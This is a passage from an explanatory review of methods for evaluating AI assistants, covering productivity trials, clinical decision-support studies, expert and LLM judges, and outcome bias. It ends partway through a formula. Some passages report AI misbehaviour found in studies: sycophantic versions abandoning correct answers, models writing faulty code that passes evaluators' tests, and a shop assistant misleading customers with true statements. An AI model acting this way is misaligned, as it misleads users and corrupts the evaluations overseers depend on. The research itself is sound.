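The 19% figure describes the tools of early 2025, used by people who knew their projects extremely well, and Becker and colleagues warned against applying it to other settings or later models. In February, METR (2026) reported on an attempt to repeat the trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 jobs. Ten developers from the original trial were 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect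 on speed in either group.

METR believes the true gain was probably larger, because developers who expected the most from AI avoided the experiment. Some refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason, and one participant finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others.

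In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data and found a 6% speedup overall and a 12% speedup on jobs where developers had expected AI to help substantially. That fits METR's suspicion about the missing jobs, but a reanalysis can't recover times for jobs that were never submitted. AI tools had become so popular that METR struggled to maintain a comparison group.

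METR has since tried cheaper methods. In an exploratory analysis from the same month, METR had a language model read 5,305 records of seven staff members working with a coding assistant and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimates implied that the staff worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with AI. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit and the true productivity gain as substantially lower. This method replaces the developer's guess about how long the work would have taken without AI with a model's guess, which may be more consistent but isn't a measurement.

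### Accuracy on one task, approval on another

Users may also prefer an assistant for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one language model. The baseline had no special instructions. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, the "soft-sycophantic" version to be supportive and criticize only gently, and the "hard-sycophantic" version to agree even at the expense of the facts.

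They asked each version factual questions, then repeatedly challenged its answers and argued for a wrong one. Final accuracy was 81.9% for the objective version, 59.6% for the baseline, 44.7% for soft-sycophantic and 8.7% for hard-sycophantic. On ordinary test questions without pressure, all four scored between 53% and 55%. The instructions therefore affected how readily the model abandoned an answer far more than they affected its knowledge.

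Naveed and Fain then had 200 people use one of the four versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics. On five-point scales, the objective version scored 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than the others for respect and about half a point lower for satisfaction. It also scored half a point lower than the baseline for trust. Neither sycophantic version differed significantly from the baseline on these ratings, despite the large differences in accuracy.

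Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. The plastics task has no correct answer to compare with the ratings, and people who rated the objective version poorly may never have seen it resist pressure to change a correct answer. The study therefore can't show that users would prefer a less accurate reply in the same conversation. The instructions also changed both tone and agreement, so users may have disliked the objective version's tone more than its disagreement.

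A second experiment came closer to testing both together. In it, 198 people drafted emails, got feedback from one of the four versions and revised. A language model graded the emails against an English test's scoring guide. Final quality did not differ detectably between the versions, but the task may have been too easy for the feedback to matter much.

The index fund results and Liang and colleagues' 200-person shopping study are better evidence that approval and success can diverge within a single task. Naveed and Fain add a warning for developers who choose between versions of a model by user ratings. Users rate only the conversations they had, which may never have exposed the model's tendency to abandon a correct answer.

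### Whose goal, and which tasks

A score measures whether people reached a goal, so somebody has to choose the goal. Greubel and colleagues chose earning more money from the same investment, a goal few participants would dispute. In METR's trial, the developers chose their own tasks, so they were not judged by somebody else's idea of useful work.

However, access to an assistant can change which goals people pursue. Epoch AI, a research group, analyzed the work behind OpenAI's Codex software and points out that some of the code might have been too expensive to write without AI. Suppose an assistant helps someone build in one hour a tool that would have taken 20 hours by hand. If they would have built it anyway, the assistant saves them 19 hours. If they would have done without it, the benefit is the tool's value to them minus the hour spent building it. In METR's May 2026 survey, respondents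 reported a median threefold increase in speed from AI, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. These self-reports have the weaknesses that the 2025 trial exposed, but respondents evidently distinguished speed from value.

Researchers also tend to choose tasks that are easy to score. Lepine, Weeratunga and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluations at Work* that tests of language models mostly use narrow, self-contained tasks that don't correspond well to actual jobs, where one piece of work depends on another and much of the relevant knowledge is local. They compare this to the admission test for American medical schools, which predicts students' results in multiple-choice exams but not their clinical performance in the first year of residency. Field experiments are closer to real work, but researchers often see only the finished product and can't tell how the assistant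 contributed.

Scoring only decisions that have a right answer can leave out more important ones, as the index fund experiment shows. Participants decided how much to invest and which provider to use, and the researchers scored only the second decision. At the experiment's average returns, investing everything instead of the minimum allowed raised the expected payout by about 94 pence, while choosing the right provider was worth at most about 9 pence. The researchers had good reason not to score the amount invested, since the right amount depends on how much risk a person is willing to take. They also had participants choose the amount before any advice was available. A real adviser's influence on that choice could matter far more to the client than help choosing a provider.

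### Passing the check and paying for it later

A result can pass an automatic check and still be useless. In an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues discuss, programmers with an AI assistant finished a simple web server 56% faster. Their program only had to pass automatic tests, which they could see while they worked. Code for a large project also has to fit with the existing code, and other people must be able to understand and change it. The problem is worse if developers have trained the assistant to pass checks. The models in Wen and colleagues' study had learned to write faulty programs that passed their evaluators' simple tests.

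METR's trial set a higher standard by having developers submit their work for review, usually by another member of the project, and counting the time they spent on requested changes toward the total. Studies of company and public records often count lines of code or contributions instead, which is easier, but an assistant can raise both counts by writing longer code or splitting one change into several.

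Review catches only the faults that a reviewer notices, and others appear months later. Suppose AI cuts a four-hour job to three hours, but half of these jobs later need a three-hour repair. An experiment that stops at delivery would show a 25% saving, but over the life of the code the average job would take four and a half hours, 12.5% more than before. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) therefore recommends measuring defects, security and ease of maintenance as well as time to delivery. Some developers in METR's later experiment said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation they produced, differed with and without AI. In such cases, the difference in completion times partly reflects differences in the work produced.

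### Taking the assistant away

Success can also depend on the assistant staying available. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of fraction problems, with or without a chatbot that had the solutions. People with the chatbot solved more of them. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. In the first experiment, the group that had used the chatbot solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the group that never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%.

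That gap was probably too large, because the analysis dropped participants who failed too many of the early problems, and the chatbot had helped weak participants stay in. A second experiment screened people before the chatbot appeared and found a smaller difference: the chatbot group solved 71% and the group without it 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Participants who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst, at 65%, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%. People chose how to use the chatbot, so this comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the difference.

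An evaluator who stopped before the last three problems would have recorded only the chatbot's benefit. The later loss matters a great deal to people who will have to work without help, such as a student facing an exam, and perhaps very little to an accountant who will always have the software. The experiments lasted about 15 minutes and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so the results don't show whether the loss persists or whether people would have tried harder with more at stake. Adding an unassisted test at the end of an experiment takes little time, and evaluators of tutoring in particular should include one.

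### Help with no answer key

Many people ask AI assistants questions whose answers can't be scored as right or wrong. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision.

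People rated the AI adviser 0.98 standard deviations higher than the human advisers for rationality and 0.92 higher for trustworthiness. The preference remained among the roughly two-thirds who believed that their human adviser was human. Yet donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The study was too small to exclude a moderate effect, and its results are compatible with the AI having reduced donations by about £10 or raised them by about £1, compared with no advice.

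Donations may have been similar partly because the AI adapted to the person it was advising. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was about £37, almost the same as for the human advisers. The AI also affirmed what the person was inclined to do more often than human advisers did, in 87% of conversations compared with 47%.

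An AI that tries to persuade people can both change their behavior and receive high ratings. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI competed with professional fundraisers to get people to donate from a £1 bonus. The AI raised 14.7 percentage points more of the bonus than the fundraisers did, and people again rated it more highly. The amount donated measures success for the fundraiser but doesn't show whether the donors were better off.

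Donations are exactly measurable in both experiments, but a larger gift is no more correct than a smaller one. The result with ChatGPT doesn't show that the advice was worthless, since a person may give the same amount for better reasons or feel more at ease with the decision. The same difficulty affects creative work, help with deciding what to aim for, and advice about whether to leave a job or a partner, where the right choice depends on what the person values. It also affects comfort after a death and company on a lonely evening, where there may be no task to complete. Other questions have answers that come too late for an experiment, such as whether a treatment will prevent a relapse in ten years.

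Researchers can still score an adviser's factual claims in such conversations, for example about what a charity does with its money or what a new job pays. But scoring each fact separately would miss the kind of paltering (misleading people with true statements) that Liang and colleagues found in their simulated shop.

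## Expert panels judging decisions and advice

When a question has no answer key, researchers can ask experts to judge the decision or the advice itself. A doctor, for example, can often say whether a treatment was sensible long before anyone knows whether the patient will relapse. Expert panels are the most direct way to measure decision quality, but a good decision doesn't guarantee a good result. Two studies of the same AI tool in Kenyan clinics measured both decision quality and results.

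### How a panel works

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied a tool called AI Consult in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, runs the tool on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of Penda's patients. The tool checks their notes as they type and shows green for no concerns, yellow for moderate concerns, or a red warning that they must acknowledge before continuing. The clinical officers make the final decision.

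The researchers drew a random sample of 5,666 visits from about 40,000, because a panel could not read them all. They removed details that identified patients and hid whether the clinician had used the tool. The raters knew nothing about the study except that the visits took place in Kenyan clinics with certain resources.

Raters used a scoring guide to score the history-taking, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, where a 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. Three physicians on the research team agreed on a reference example for each score. The panel's 108 physicians then rated the visits independently. About a quarter of the visits had two raters, whose ratings each counted for half, and the rest had one. Other panels discuss disputed cases and call in another expert if they still disagree. Recording the independent ratings before any discussion is important, because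 afterward nobody can tell how much the experts disagreed.

Ideally, the raters also don't know how the patient fared, since a bad result can make a reasonable decision look careless.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who pass most cases will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each pass 80% of cases and agree on 80% of them. If each passed 80% at random, they would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Here it is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. In 100 such cases, each rater fails 20 but they both fail only 10, so a clinic that investigated the failures would get quite different lists from the two raters.

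The Penda study used Fleiss' kappa, a related statistic that doesn't require the same two people to rate every case. For whether a visit contained an error, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.29, which is too low to judge a clinician on one physician's rating of one visit. This matters less when comparing two large groups because random misjudgments largely average out, though they still tend to make a real difference between the groups look smaller than it is. Misjudgments that favor one group are more serious, and a larger sample doesn't remove them.

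### Fewer errors at Penda

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly selected half of the clinicians at each clinic. During the main seven weeks of the study, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in history-taking, 10% fewer in investigations, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. For treatment, this meant one fewer error in every 14 visits. These figures imply that the panel found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

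Patients reported far fewer problems. When Penda phoned them eight days after the visit, 4.3% of those whose clinician did not have the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% of those whose clinician had it. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to detect a difference of that size, and only about 39% of patients answered. Many patients presumably recover from a cough or fever whether or not the treatment is right, so such a survey would rarely detect an unnecessary antibiotic.

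An evaluator who treated patients' seeking care elsewhere as a sign of poor treatment would have favored inappropriate prescriptions. Among patients who had received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were responding to whether they felt their need for medicine had been met.

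The panel could judge only what clinicians wrote down, and by the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Ratings of history-taking, which improved most, are especially likely to depend on how much clinicians write, because a rater can't give credit for a question that the clinician asked but didn't record. Better notes can't easily explain all of the improvement, though, because the panel also found fewer inappropriate prescriptions.

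The tool alone may not have been enough to reduce treatment errors. In the first month, they fell by only 4%, a drop that could have been due to chance. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physician raters.

### A trial that followed the patients

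In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure, which meant that within 14 days a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians independently reviewed each reported event. They discussed any disagreement, and a third member settled those they could not resolve.

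Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjusted result probably favored the tool when the raw rates did not because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. The tool could have prevented as many as 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused one extra failure per 1,000.

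The panel also graded notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis or treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. Several narrower checks, such as correct antibiotic use in patients with fever, showed no improvement, although some of these involved few patients. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups.

The tool may have improved decisions without changing many patients' results within two weeks. It may also have improved the notes more than the care. The trial could not settle this because its designers had planned for a large effect, with failures falling from 2% to 1%. Detecting a modest change in rare events such as hospitalization would take more than 100,000 patients, according to simulations that Agweyu and colleagues cite.

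WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a case that both measures could miss. A clinical officer using AI Consult heard a heart murmur in an infant, which she said she would have missed on any other day, and a specialist confirmed a defect. If she had missed the murmur, the child might have seemed fine for 14 days, and a physician reading the notes could not have known about it.

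Panels can also help explain why a tool has little effect. They can show how often clinicians disregard good advice, which an outcome count alone does not reveal. The physician panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed only 20% of the warnings fully and 57% partly, and the panel thought their response unjustified in 72% of cases.

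Results from the panel study also came out sooner. Korom and colleagues released their results in July 2025, about three months after the last visit. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled their last patient that month, submitted their paper in December and published it in June 2026.

### Experts with different standards

The Penda raters shared ideas about what a correct diagnosis is, but experts may have less in common when they judge emotional support. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented users with mental health problems. They spent 90 minutes practicing with the scoring guide and discussing their differences, then scored each reply on eight qualities.

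The raters still agreed poorly. The study used the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 for individual qualities, below the usual minimum of 0.40 for "fair" agreement. The raters disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than about those on attention disorders, but only by about a seventh of a point on the five-point scale.

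Interviews showed that much of the disagreement was deliberate. For example, the psychiatrists rated how well each reply made the chatbot's limits clear. The strictest wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of replies a 2, for an average of 2.1. The most lenient accepted any reply that suggested professional help and wasn't presented as therapy, and gave an average of 3.8.

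Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such scores produces a standard that no expert holds, and that adding raters won't fix the problem. This is a serious objection to training a chatbot on the averages, but it matters less when researchers compare two chatbots, because a psychiatrist who is equally strict with both doesn't change the difference between their scores. If the chatbots differ on the disputed point, for example because only one always adds a reminder that it is an AI, the choice of experts may decide which scores higher. Evaluators should therefore report each expert's ratings separately, though three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each view is in the profession.

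The strictest psychiatrist also pointed out that raters couldn't know how isolated users were, whom they might consult or what they would do next. Panels judging advice about careers and relationships have the same problem. A recommendation to take a lower-paid job may be good for someone who wants more time with their children but bad for someone with debts. Researchers can reduce the problem by recording the user's aims before the conversation, as Baier does in the Kenyan career trial, and showing those aims to the panel.

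### Advice that reads well

In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. For each request, they collected the most upvoted comment, another highly rated comment, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. They hid the sources and had 161 people rate the replies and rank them, first by overall effectiveness and then by likely benefit over several months. Both models' replies ranked above the most upvoted comments both times, and their lead grew when raters considered the longer term.

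Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the raters were experts only in a loose sense. They were online workers who also had jobs such as teacher, recruiter, therapist or personal trainer. They typically spent 21 minutes on the task at $8 an hour, or about $2.80 each. The whole panel cost roughly $450, which is very little for more than 1,200 evaluations, but each person judged only two requests and had little opportunity to develop a consistent standard.

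A second experiment suggests that the raters may have favored length and polish. GPT-4o's replies averaged 191 words, against 113 for the most upvoted comments. The researchers had a model revise both kinds of reply. When the model found and filled gaps itself, the human comments grew to 317 words and ranked first for overall effectiveness. When it followed the first panel's suggestions and kept roughly to the original length, the human comments averaged 120 words and ranked last. The longer comments may have contained better advice, so the experiment can't show that length alone was responsible. Testing that would require replies of equal length, which the researchers avoided because they wanted realistic revisions.

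Hiding the source also worked only partly. Raters labeled the models' replies as AI-written much more often than they did the human comments, though they mislabeled about one in five human comments too. Raters who favor or distrust AI could therefore have let that affect their judgments.

Outside raters have one advantage over the user because the chatbot isn't flattering them. But they still rate the advice before seeing its results, and nobody checked whether the people on Reddit followed any of it or became more disciplined.

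### An economic model instead of a panel

Economists have tried to avoid disagreement between raters by comparing advice with a mathematical standard. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 American adults to write requests for advice on spending and investing. They then simulated 1,000 people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22 to 89, while earning, losing jobs and receiving uncertain investment returns.

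In one example, a simulated 22-year-old earns $29,480 and has no savings. The program finds a request from a similar person, inserts the 22-year-old's figures and sends it to the model. The advice is to save 15–30% of income, start an emergency fund and invest in a broad stock fund. A second model converts this into amounts by taking the midpoint of the range, 22.5%, and putting $1,000 of the resulting $6,633 into safe savings and the rest into stocks. The program then draws the year's pay changes and investment returns at random and repeats the process for age 23.

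The standard is a life cycle model, which calculates the best choices for someone who wants to spend well over a whole lifetime. It values a year's spending, c, as

u(c) = c¹⁻ᵞ ÷ (1 − γ)

where γ measures how much the person dislikes risk. If γ is 2, the formula becomes −1/c. Spending $40,000 in each of two years then scores −0.050 (with c in thousands of dollars), while spending $60,000 and then $20,000 scores −0.067. The total spending is the same, but the lean year costs more than the rich year gains. The model therefore recommends saving in good years and using those savings after a job loss.

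GPT-5.2's advice did well on the broad principles, leading more than 99% of the simulated people to invest in stocks and reducing their share of stocks after age 45. It did worse on the details, making people cut spending too sharply after losing a job, even when they had savings, and spend too little in retirement. The advice on spending improved when the researchers wrote a more technical request with full financial information.

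The simulation could also detect unequal treatment. Choukhmane and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the gap in the share of stocks recommended to men and women came from differences in what they wrote. The remaining third appeared when the researchers changed only the stated gender in otherwise identical requests. A panel that rated replies one at a time could easily miss the effect of gender, because each reply might look reasonable on its own.

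A warm tone is unlikely to affect a score calculated by formula, and the simulation covers decades, which is too long for a trial. But the life cycle model still has to make assumptions about people's aims, which aren't known. It assumes that people care about their own spending in a particular way, and it doesn't allow borrowing. Someone who wants to leave money to their children could sensibly spend less in retirement than it recommends. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* reports Choukhmane's own view that there are no clear benchmarks for how advice should vary between different kinds of people.

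The simulated people also follow every recommendation. Their typical retirement savings exceeded $1 million, while *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) reports that around 40% of the people who wrote the requests had less than $10,000. That comparison can't show what the advice would do for the people who wrote the requests, because they are of different ages and may ignore a recommendation to save a fifth of their income. The study shows that the advice is mostly sound by one economic standard, but not whether people act on it.

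### Language models as judges

Experts are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly ask language models to do the rating. A UK trial of personal advice used one to check conversations for unsafe recommendations. Korom and colleagues had two OpenAI models rate all the visits using the same form as their physicians. The figures show how much AI Consult reduced errors, according to each rater.

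| Part of the visit | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 47% | 46% |
| Investigations | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Treatment | 13% | 22% | 19% |

The models' ratings agreed with those of individual physicians more closely than the physicians' ratings agreed with each other. For errors in history-taking, kappa was 0.28 for GPT-4.1 and 0.31 for o3, compared with 0.26 between physicians. Yet both models' ratings showed a considerably larger benefit for history-taking and treatment than the physicians' ratings did. Agreement on individual cases doesn't guarantee agreement on whether a tool works.

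One possible reason, according to Korom and colleagues, is that the OpenAI models grading the notes favored the same things as the OpenAI model behind AI Consult, whose feedback clinicians had already used to revise those notes. Alternatively, the models may have graded more consistently than the physicians, whose random misjudgments would have made the real benefit look smaller. Researchers could investigate by adding a judge from another developer and by checking whether the models give higher scores than physicians do specifically to visits that used the tool.

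Some researchers train models to judge as experts would. *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026) checks how well three experts agreed on 267 AI replies, counting scores of 1 or 2 as inadequate and 3 to 5 as adequate. Such checks matter because a model can only learn the standards in its training data. A model trained on the average scores of Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists would reproduce a compromise that none of the three endorsed.

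MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a much larger use of automated judging. Researchers and outside experts defined 809 behaviors, some desirable, such as recommending professional help, and some harmful, such as encouraging dependence. For each behavior, a simulated user holds six conversations with each of ten AI models, for a total of 48,540. A judge model then decides whether the behavior occurred. The conversations have several turns because some failures develop gradually. In one conversation, a model first asked a student for ideas but eventually supplied a complete essay.

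The models showed desirable behaviors in 69% of the relevant tests and avoided harmful ones in 53%. They did worst at supporting learning. The simulated users deliberately put the models under pressure, so these percentages don't estimate how often the behaviors occur in ordinary use.

An outside panel checked the judge on 18 of the behaviors. Its majority verdict matched the judge's in 83% of cases, with a kappa of 0.67. The kappa is much higher than in the earlier example with 80% agreement because chance agreement was only about 50%. The experts agreed less well with each other, especially on some behaviors, so part of the judge's apparent accuracy comes from comparing it with the majority rather than with each expert.

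MIT Media Lab states that the scores don't directly measure effects on users. A model that writes a student's essay fails a test of supporting learning, with good reason. Finding out whether students learn less as a result would require testing real students who had used the model.

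## Outcome bias: experiments on judging advice by how things turned out

An expert panel can judge advice before anyone knows its results, but users usually judge it afterward, when they know things the adviser could not have known. Outcome bias is judging a decision better or worse because of a result the decider could not have foreseen. It is a problem for hindsight ratings, including those that exposed the misleading shop assistant in Liang and colleagues' experiments, because users can give low ratings for bad luck as well as for bad advice.

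### One operation, two results

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. Students rated this decision once after reading that the operation succeeded and once after reading that the man died, with other cases in between. The scale ran from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when he lived and −0.05 when he died.

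Across seven such pairs, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. Many students remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the design probably understated the bias. The researchers asked eight students whether results ought to count. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias. So did the ratings of all four who believed they had ignored the results.

Students might have suspected that the physician knew more than the case described, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. People used a scale from −30 to 30 to rate the decision to take an 80% chance of $300 instead of a certain $200. They rated it 7.5 when the gamble won and −6.5 when it lost.

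In another experiment, students imagined a classmate choosing card decks for both of them. Each red card would win them $20 each. The classmate drew first from a deck with an unknown share of red cards, then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching makes more sense after a loss, because a black card suggests that the unknown deck has few red ones. Yet when the classmate lost both times, 12 of 29 students became less willing to let the classmate decide again, and 3 became more willing. When the classmate won both times, 1 became less willing and 13 became more willing.

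In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier answer.

| Who decided to operate | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

These are large effects, although they come from a single medical story. Only 44 participants said the result should not count, and they too rated the decision higher after a success. Most of the others thought it should count, so they were applying a different standard from the one decision researchers use rather than making a slip. Neither study included people who saw no result, so the figures don't show how much success raises ratings and how much failure lowers them.

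Hindsight bias is a separate error, in which people believe they could have foreseen the result. Baron and Hershey describe experiments from 1975 in which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told people how a situation had ended, then asked what probability they would have given that ending beforehand. These people gave higher probabilities than those who did not know the ending. Outcome bias can distort how people judge a decision even when everyone agrees on the probabilities, as with the 8% risk of death. Someone whose savings shrink after advice to buy shares may make both errors. Writing down the probabilities in advance helps only with hindsight bias.

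### Blaming a machine and blaming a person

Experiments comparing AI with human deciders have produced mixed results, partly because they test different things. In *Artificial fairness?*, Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021) described a police decision made by either an officer or an algorithm, after which crime fell or stayed the same. Success made the decision seem fairer in both cases, with no detectable difference in the size of the effect, although the researchers had expected the result to matter more for the algorithm. *For Me or Against Me?*, which reports six experiments, also found that people considered favorable decisions fairer whoever made them, but when the decision went against them, they considered an AI fairer than a human, apparently because they saw it as unemotional.

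Studies of blame disagree more sharply. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, told 513 people about a human, company or robot that managed a farm and used a polluting fertilizer. In one version, a dry season left the groundwater badly polluted and many people fell ill. In the other, rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody fell ill. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company. They even blamed the robot less than when nobody fell ill, but this difference was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it didn't, so the finding needs to be replicated. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* describes experiments that conflict with this, in which people judged machines mainly by the harm they caused and judged them more harshly than humans for accidents.

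Blame also doesn't reliably indicate how people rate advice. A person may blame the company behind a chatbot for a bad result and still consider the chatbot's advice terrible, or blame nobody and never use the chatbot again.

*Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) comes closer to testing how people judge an adviser's record. Its 900 participants saw series of eight successes and failures, attributed to an AI's stock predictions, a person's stock predictions or rolls of dice. They then decided whether to count on the next result being a success. Swapping the successes and failures in a mostly unsuccessful series made people more likely to count on a success, by 61 percentage points for the human, 56 for the AI and 30 for the dice. A simple test showed no significant difference between human and AI, but a more detailed analysis found a somewhat stronger reaction to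 the human's record. The reaction to the dice was not necessarily a mistake, because participants didn't know what number counted as a success and past rolls gave them a clue.

In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska asked 212 people to imagine decisions that went badly after advice from an AI or a human expert. Among those who imagined following wrong advice, willingness to use the same source again did not differ significantly between the AI and the expert. The study included no good outcomes for comparison, so it can't measure outcome bias.

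Evaluators should therefore expect outcomes to bias ratings of AI advice, as they bias ratings of human advice. The bias may differ in size between the two, which matters when a study compares a chatbot with a human adviser.

### Can AI advice reduce the bias?

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organization that applies behavioral research to policy, tested whether a language model could help. In BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), 3,793 British and American adults imagined driving a taxi passenger to the airport. A very accurate app showed that 15% of drivers who took the motorway arrived late, compared with 11% of those who took a route through an industrial area. In the scenario, participants took the industrial route. Half then read that the passenger caught the flight, and the other half read that they got stuck behind a truck and the passenger missed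 it. All participants then chose a route for the next airport trip.

One late arrival provides almost no information about the route. If the app's figure came from 1,000 trips, another late trip would raise it from 11.0% to 11.1%. Yet the share of people choosing the motorway was 32 percentage points higher after the missed flight among those without AI, and only 10 points higher among those who received a model's advice before answering.

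The advice may have worked simply by telling people which route to take. BIT's regression table appears to have the labels for the two results swapped. If they are switched to match the text, the table implies that advice cut the share choosing the motorway from about 65% to 31% after a missed flight, and from about 33% to 20% after a successful trip. So people moved toward the better route even after a successful trip, when they had no reason to leave it. A version of the model that asked reflective questions instead of giving answers did not significantly reduce the bias, and neither did making the advice optional.

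Dropout also weakens the finding. About 94% of the group without AI finished the survey, compared with 70% of the group that received advice. BIT calculated that, under worst-case assumptions about who left, some of its results could shrink substantially or reverse. The experiment measured people's next choice, whereas Baron and Hershey asked people to rate a decision already made.

An investment experiment, *Can advisors eliminate the outcome bias in judgements and outcome-based emotions?*, found that advice could remove outcome bias from people's judgments if it made clear how good the decision was. Advised people still reacted more emotionally to bad results than unadvised people did, so people can regret an unlucky result even when they judge the decision accurately.

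In the taxi experiment, the model commented on a choice it had not recommended. An assistant whose own advice had failed could make the same argument, that the user was just unlucky, even if that were false. This is another reason to ask about results outside the chat.

### When a result is evidence

Ignoring results altogether would also be a mistake. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge who doesn't know what the decider knew can learn something about it from the result. Their students had all the physician's information, but real patients seldom do. People who face similar decisions repeatedly can also use results to learn the odds.

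The more advisers' success rates differ, the more one result should change a judge's mind. Suppose half of advisers are careful and succeed 90% of the time, while the other half are careless and succeed 30% of the time. After one failure, the probability that the adviser is careless is 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.1), or 88%. If the two kinds instead succeed 70% and 60% of the time, the probability that the adviser is the worse kind is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.3), or 57%, only slightly more than the 50% the judge started with. A judge who already knew the adviser's reasoning and the true odds would learn nothing from the failure.

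In the simulated shop, a bad purchase often revealed a baseless promise, but a customer who happened to get the promised feature would have seen nothing wrong. An evaluator with the shop's list of features could have identified every baseless promise. The best evidence for judging advice is therefore what the assistant knew or could have checked, and the result is a substitute when that information is missing.

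### Telling 70% from 60%

Suppose one assistant's advice succeeds 70% of the time and another's 60%, and somebody tries each on one case. If the two results are independent, there are four possibilities:

| Result | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0.7 × 0.6 | 42% |
| Only the better advice succeeds | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| Only the worse advice succeeds | 0.3 × 0.6 | 18% |
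| Both fail | 0.3 × 0.4 | 12% |

The comparison ends in a tie more than half the time. When it doesn't, it favors the worse assistant in 18 of 46 cases (39%).

The number of cases needed for a reliable comparison of two success rates, p₁ and p₂, is approximately

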